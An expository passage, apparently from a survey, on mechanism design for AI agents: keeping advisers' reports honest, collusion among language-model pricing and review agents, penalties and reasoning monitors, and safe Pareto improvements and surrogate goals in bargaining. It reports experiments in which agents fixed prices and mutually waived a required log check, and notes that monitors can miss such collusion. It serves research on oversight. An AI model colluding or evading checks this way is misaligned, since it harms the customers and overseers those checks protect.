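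1. Software turns each report into an official record of its claims and evidence, leaving out mere persuasion.
2. The mechanism uses all these records to choose the outcome.
3. A separate evaluation determines each adviser's pay from evidence the adviser didn't write, such as inspections, hidden tests or other advisers' reports.
4. The written explanation draws on the recorded decision and its evidence, so it can't introduce new reasons afterwards.

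Asking one model to decide and then to evaluate isn't enough if it still sees the paid report, or a summary the report has influenced. Della Penna measures the remaining influence as leakage, ε. This is the largest amount by which the probability of any verdict can differ from its probability in a clean evaluation. Honest advice remains the best strategy if

m > D + 2Lε,

where m is the least pay an adviser would lose by misreporting under a clean evaluation, D is the most it could gain outside its pay by steering the decision, and L is the difference between the highest and lowest payment. The factor of 2 is there because leakage can make an honest report look worse and a false one look better.

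For example, suppose m is $30, D is $15 and L is $100. With a leakage of 0.05, the right side is $25, so honesty is more profitable. With a leakage of 0.10, the right side is $35 and the guarantee fails. Doubling all the payments would restore it, because m would rise to $60 and the right side only to $55. But with a leakage of 0.20, higher payments make manipulation more profitable, because 2Lε grows faster than m.

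The operator can also use the clean evaluation in a random share of cases. In this example, with a leakage of 0.10, checking slightly more than 25% of cases is enough. Advisers must not be able to predict or influence which cases get checked, or they could lie only in the others.

Paying advisers for the quality of the joint decision becomes less effective as more of them know the same thing, since one report then rarely changes the result. Della Penna compares this with paying each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others. Suppose advisers are right 80% of the time and payments range from $0 to $1:

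| Advisers who observe the same fact | Most that honesty can gain if pay depends on the joint decision | Gain from honesty if pay depends on agreeing with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.32 | $0.36 |
| 5 | $0.15 | $0.48 |
| 11 | $0.03 | $0.58 |

The separate evaluation therefore uses overlapping information to solve a problem that self-resolution creates. But it assumes the other advisers are independent. If one company controls six of the 11, those six can repeat the same lie and reward each other for agreeing. Della Penna acknowledges that leaving out an adviser's own report doesn't help when one owner has several identities, and that collusion needs a separate remedy.

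The inequality is also hard to satisfy when the adviser wants the contract itself. A builder that stands to earn $50,000 from the job won't be honest for a $100 fee. Leakage is hard to measure too. An operator can swap the adviser's report for another and see whether the verdicts change, which can reveal leakage but can't rule it out. Della Penna suggests adding carefully measured randomness to the evaluation, which guarantees an upper limit on leakage but makes the verdicts less informative. He proposes experiments with language models but reports no results.

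### Rules that tempt colluders to betray each other

The auction format affects how stable collusion is. Suppose Alder values an item at 100 and Birch values it at 90, and they agree to let Alder win it cheaply. In a second-price auction, Alder bids 100, Birch bids 0, and Alder pays nothing. Birch can't profit by breaking the agreement, because it would have to outbid Alder and pay 100 for an item it values at 90. In a first-price auction, Alder has to bid low to get the item cheaply. If it bids 5, Birch can bid 6 and make a profit of 84.

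First-price rules therefore make a single act of collusion riskier, but they also give honest bidders a reason to understate their values. Repeating the auction reduces the risk to colluders, since Alder can punish Birch next time. Fish and colleagues' bidders kept their bids low in repeated first-price auctions. After each auction, they learned either the winning bid or how low they could have bid and still won, which would make a betrayal easy to notice.

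Hiding such information may help prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran pricing games with agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied what the agents knew, how far ahead they planned and how many took part.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |
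| One patient agent and one shortsighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler program that keeps learning by trial and error | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Using models of different sizes did almost nothing to reduce collusion, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Differences in planning horizon, information or type of algorithm worked better. Adding sellers helped only once there were at least four, and three sellers charged more than two did. An operator that wants variety should therefore check that the agents behave differently, because different model names don't guarantee it. The operator also can't easily dictate how patient companies' agents should be.

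### Blocking messages can backfire

Cutting off communication makes explicit agreements harder but doesn't fully prevent collusion, since Anthropic's agents matched prices without a private channel. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a case in which a narrow channel helped cause the collusion.

In that experiment, two agents checked each other's programming work. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after seeing a complete log, but logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and each message could hold only 200. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, and accepting usually earned more than rejecting. Many pairs began accepting each other's work based on summaries. Cahyono calls this collusion because both agents waived a check meant to protect somebody else.

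He then saved 15 such histories for each of three models and restarted them with one change at a time. The table shows how often both agents accepted unverified work afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
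| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| No reward, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was fairly weak because it only cancelled the 10 points for a correct acceptance, but the agents kept colluding when they had nothing left to gain. Replacing one agent didn't solve the problem while the reward continued. When the new agent ran on a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

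Removing the limit on messages worked immediately. Agents that had been colluding could now read the full logs, and they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Before punishing agents for breaking a rule, an operator should check that they can follow it. This remedy wouldn't help with price-fixing, where agents can already compete honestly but earn more by fixing prices. Cahyono also tried two market games but couldn't use the results, because new agents didn't compete at the start.

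### Warnings, penalties and audits

Telling agents not to collude is easy but unreliable. Garra found that a warning lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable improvement from a written ban. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, report that warnings are often not enough when nothing in the environment enforces them.

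Enforcement did much better in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment. They published a list of violations and sanctions in advance. One program looked for signs of collusion in public market results, and another applied the listed sanctions and recorded them in a permanent log. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The difference from Cahyono's results may be partly because these sanctions applied while the agents were still learning how to deal with each other, whereas Cahyono's penalties came after a habit had formed.

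The size of a penalty should depend on the harm. If colluding sellers face a fixed fine, charging more doesn't increase it, so they may as well charge the monopoly price. Damages that grow with the overcharge remove this incentive. If a seller overcharges by x, regulators catch it with probability q, and it then pays k times the overcharge, it keeps on average

(1 − qk)x.

With triple damages and a 20% chance of getting caught, the seller still keeps 40% of the overcharge on average. If the chance of getting caught is 40%, it loses money on average by charging more than the competitive price. Garra found that expected damages of this kind brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Adding a third seller that set random prices worked even better. But Garra used only one language model, and somebody would have to pay for a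 real seller that ignored its own profit.

Setting damages also requires an estimate of what the price would have been without collusion. In the electricity study, some high prices came from the structure of the grid, so a regulator that looked only at prices could punish agents that hadn't colluded.

Reading the agents' reasoning may provide better evidence of collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that agents should be certified before they make market decisions. In its experiments, other language models read an agent's private reasoning and estimated the probability that the agent was colluding. These models could miss agents that charge the same price out of habit and never write about it. Testing new agents could also give false reassurance, since Cahyono's models followed the rule when they started fresh and broke it after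 working together for a while. An inspector would need to test agents with the memories they have built up in use.

For a one-off decision such as the road, there may be no earlier behaviour to inspect, so the operator would have to audit the reports. Alder gains 10 by claiming that the road is worth 100. If the operator audits one report in five and always detects an exaggeration this large, a penalty above 50 makes the lie unprofitable. The operator should collect the penalty as a deposit before bidding starts, because an agent registered under a false name may have no money to pay it afterwards.

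## Threats and commitments between negotiating agents

An audit can expose a false report, but a negotiator can also gain from a threat it fully intends to carry out. If Alder and Birch can share $100 and get nothing without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution gives each $50. Now suppose Alder binds its agent to run $10 of advertisements against Birch if the talks fail, and these would cost Birch $40 in sales. The product of their gains is then

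(x + 10)(140 − x),

where x is Alder's share, and it is highest when Alder gets $65. The advertisements would hurt both companies, but they would hurt Birch more, so Alder gains $15 without running them.

Alder can also gain by giving up its freedom to compromise. If it visibly binds its agent to accept no less than $70, Birch can only choose between $30 and nothing. A person would find it hard to prove that they won't back down, but an AI agent's owner might prove it by showing the agent's code. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. Transparency can also let agents verify each other's cooperative commitments.

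### Two demands for one plot

Alder and Birch both want an empty plot next to their warehouse. Each company's agent can demand the whole plot or yield. If both yield, the companies share it, and if both demand it, they end up in an expensive lawsuit. The table shows Alder's result, then Birch's, in tens of thousands of dollars.

| | Birch demands | Birch yields |
|---|---|---|
| Alder demands | −3 and −3 | 2 and 0 |
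| Alder yields | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

The numbers come from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), in which two countries want the same desert and go to war if both demand it.

If Alder expects Birch to demand with probability p, demanding is worth 2 − 5p and yielding is worth 1 − p, so Alder should demand if p is below 1/4. The game has two equilibria in which one company demands and the other yields, and each company prefers the one in which it gets the plot. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each demands a quarter of the time. They then go to court one time in 16, and each averages 0.75, less than the 1 it would get if they always shared.

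### How both sides come to commit

Private information makes a clash more likely. Suppose a few companies have such a strong legal case that a lawsuit would earn them 0.5 instead of costing them 3. Such a company always demands the plot, because it gets 0.5 rather than 0 if its rival also demands, and 2 rather than 1 if its rival yields. Only the company knows how strong its case is, and an ordinary company would also like others to believe its case is strong, so claiming to have a strong case proves nothing. But if an ordinary company binds its agent to demand the plot, a rival has as much reason to yield as it would against a company with a strong case.

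Suppose Alder thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch has a strong case or has already bound itself, and expects Birch to give way to a binding demand otherwise. Committing is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 to Alder, whereas yielding is worth at most 0.9. If Birch makes the same calculation and both commit before either sees the other's choice, each loses 3. This can happen even if neither has a strong case and both act sensibly on what they know.

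Fast commitment makes this worse if commitments take longer to verify than to make. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. Each could instead make a demand that lapses if the other has made an incompatible commitment. But the other side could exploit this by making a high demand, so each has a reason to keep its demand unconditional.

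### Making the conflict harmless

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose changing what happens when agents clash, without changing how they bargain. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. They call such an improvement safe if it holds however the agents would have played, so nobody has to predict what each agent would have demanded.

In the plot game, both companies have hired lawyers. Suppose either could have chosen not to. If neither has lawyers, two demands can't lead to a lawsuit, and the companies share the plot. But a company with lawyers can take 5 from a company without them. Each is therefore better off hiring lawyers, whatever the other does.

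The two companies could jointly give their agents new instructions to come without lawyers and bargain as well as they can, but to treat a double demand as if it cost their company 3.

| | Original game | New game, as the agents value it | New game, what the companies get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 and −3 | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 |
| Only Alder demands | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Only Birch demands | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
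| Both yield | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The argument that neither company can lose has three premises:

1. Agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. In the original game, this rules out coming without lawyers.
2. Agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The agents therefore demand in the new game exactly when they would have demanded in the original.
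3. Each result of the new game is at least as good for both companies as the matching result of the original. Here, the only difference is that a double demand gives each company 1 instead of −3.

If the agents demand a quarter of the time, each company's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The companies gain more if the agents clash more often.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the first two premises are assumptions about how agents behave. The first may fail if the agents can make further commitments of their own or meet repeatedly. The second fails if the names of the options influence what the agents choose, and some language models in Zhu and colleagues' auctions bid differently when only the wording of the rules changed.

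Each company's instructions must also depend on the other's, because a company could lose 5 if it were the only one to come without lawyers. Each can tell its agent to play the new game if the other company has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to bring lawyers and demand the plot. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that neither side gains by departing from such an arrangement, as long as the original game would on average give each at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. In the plot game that amount is 0, which a company gets by bringing lawyers and yielding.

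Mechanism designers could use the same reasoning to compare mechanisms that have several equilibria, without predicting which equilibrium the agents will reach, as *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests.

### Surrogate goals

A related idea, the surrogate goal, requires only one side to change its agent. A principal gives its agent an extra goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

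Birch could tell its agent to consider it equally bad if Alder burns $10 of its own money or spends $10 on hostile advertisements. Alder can then threaten to burn the money instead of advertising. If Birch's agent gives in as often as before, Alder wins the same concessions and pays the same $10 when the talks fail, but Birch no longer loses $40 in sales. If the talks fail one time in five, Birch saves an average of $8 per negotiation.

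So far, Alder has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. DiGiovanni suggests making it slightly cheaper for the threatener. For instance, Birch's agent could treat $9.90 of burnt money as seriously as $10 of advertisements. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) mentions another option, making the agent less likely to give in to the original threat. That could backfire if Alder ignores the surrogate goal and threatens to run the advertisements.

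Birch could also commit never to give in to any threat. But this would weaken Alder's bargaining position, and if Alder had already committed to carrying out its threat, the advertisements would run. A surrogate goal leaves Alder's bargaining position unchanged, so Alder has less reason to resist it.

### Checking the other side's instructions

Alder will go back to making threats about advertisements if it suspects that Birch's agent doesn't really mind burnt money. Surrogate goals therefore work only if the other side can verify them. Agents could show each other their code, but *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that conditional commitments requiring this may be impractical.

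Some promises are easier to check afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied such promises in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) using "token games", in which each agent privately writes down a move and the agents reveal their moves at the same time. The parties then act as they promised to for that combination of moves. For example, Alder and Birch could agree to share the plot if both agents write "demand". If Birch sued anyway, Alder would see that Birch had broken its promise.

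This check doesn't show whether Birch's agent chose its move as though it would lose 3 if both agents demanded. An agent that knew the companies would instead share the plot would always write "demand", because demanding gives it 1 rather than 0 if the other agent demands, and 2 rather than 1 if the other agent yields.

### Bargaining harder when conflict costs less

A company has the same temptation when it chooses its agent. If conflict is harmless, Alder would want its agent to demand every time. The safe Pareto improvement prevents this by having the agents value a double demand at −3. But Alder might still build a more aggressive agent beforehand because it expects the scheme's protection. If Birch then refused to take part, that agent would make a real lawsuit more likely.

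DiGiovanni discusses two possible safeguards. The first requires an agent to make the same demands as if the other side hadn't taken part. An agent could meet this requirement by demanding 60% from everyone, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. The second safeguard is stricter and rules that out. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter one is necessary. If it is, a company may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose from a threat.

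*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids the problem by keeping the losses from a clash real. In some games, the players can do this just by paying each other. They can't in the plot game, because every result except the lawsuit already gives the highest possible total of 2. They could, however, bring in an outside investor.

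The companies would agree to share the plot whatever their agents write, which gives each company 1. If only one agent writes "demand", the other agent's company pays that agent's company 1, so they end up with 2 and 0 as before. If both write "demand", each company pays the investor 4 and ends up with −3. The investor buys the right to these payments in advance. If both agents write "demand" one time in 16, the right is worth 0.5, and splitting that price between the companies raises each one's average from 0.75 to 1. The scheme doesn't reward a more aggressive agent, because when both write "demand" each company still loses as much as it would have in the lawsuit.

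Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that this is a safe Pareto improvement if the investor is willing to pay something and cannot influence the agents, and if the companies make no other commitments before the sale. The companies must also not learn the price before the agents choose, because the price would reveal how likely the investor thinks a clash is. The investor is making an ordinary bet and can lose money.

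### Disagreeing over which improvement to adopt

Instead of agreeing to share the plot if both agents demand it, the companies could agree that Alder gets all of it, which is still better for both than going to court and losing 3. Alder would prefer this agreement, and Birch would prefer to share. If each insists on the agreement it prefers, they may end up in court after all.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a company can still benefit by accepting whichever improvement the other proposes. For Birch, getting nothing after a clash is better than losing 3. But methods that offer improvements more often can also make agreement harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments offered improvements much more often than earlier methods did, but the payments also tended to create harder bargaining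 problems because they let players redistribute the gains. These results were calculated from the games, and no AI agents played them.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In a program game, each party submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. This alone doesn't prevent clashes. In the paper's example, two assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If both principals expect the other's program to give way to a fixed demand, both submit fixed demands and no meeting takes place.

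They therefore add a second stage. Each program keeps its original demand and adds a list of fallback outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the demands clash, the programs compare lists and choose an outcome that appears on both. If the lists have nothing in common, the clash stands.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each party does at least as well by offering certain fallbacks. If both do, each gets at least its worst result among the efficient outcomes. This floor is 1 each for the meeting but only 0 each for the plot, because giving the whole plot to the other company is also efficient. That is still better than −3, and the companies don't have to agree on a particular improvement first. A party can safely offer these fallbacks because the other side gets no more from them than it would have got by conceding completely, and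 so gains nothing by provoking a clash.

The proof assumes each party is certain the other won't bargain harder against a program that offers fallbacks. DiGiovanni's later research agenda says the published program needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the payoffs, which excludes private information about resolve. They suggest extending the result with an earlier framework by DiGiovanni and Clifton for games with conditional disclosure. For example, Alder's program might reveal the strength of Alder's legal case only to a program that would reveal the strength of Birch's in return. As with proving a price limit, this would help only if the evidence were hard to fake.

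Another objection is that a safe Pareto improvement is better than the default but not necessarily than every alternative. Alder might prefer to bind its agent to demand the plot and hope that Birch yields. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, Oesterheld identified this gap in the justification. The program-game approach is meant to close it by improving on whatever strategy each party would otherwise have chosen.

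### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a substitute threat as it would treat the original. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in one version and to burn the same amount of its own money in another. Each scenario also had a third version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

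The aim was for the model to give in to the substitute threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to answer substitute threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step method used separate conversations to detect a substitute threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one and respond to the rewritten version.
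- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely. The three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method withholds, at the point of decision, the information that the threat is harmless to the model's user, which might otherwise make the model less likely to give in.

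A surrogate goal shouldn't affect decisions that involve no threat. To check this, the researchers used 1,216 other scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points at most, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models. The three-step method therefore seems the best of these methods overall, although GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats and gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

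The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Before the researchers added special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The models could only give in or refuse, and no other agent made the threats. The experiment therefore shows that a model can imitate its own responses to ordinary threats fairly well, but it doesn't show that a threatener would trust the model to do so or would switch to the harmless threat.

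More recent models may not produce such arrangements on their own. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, the researchers' informal experience is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes plans to test this, including whether models recommend hasty commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later.
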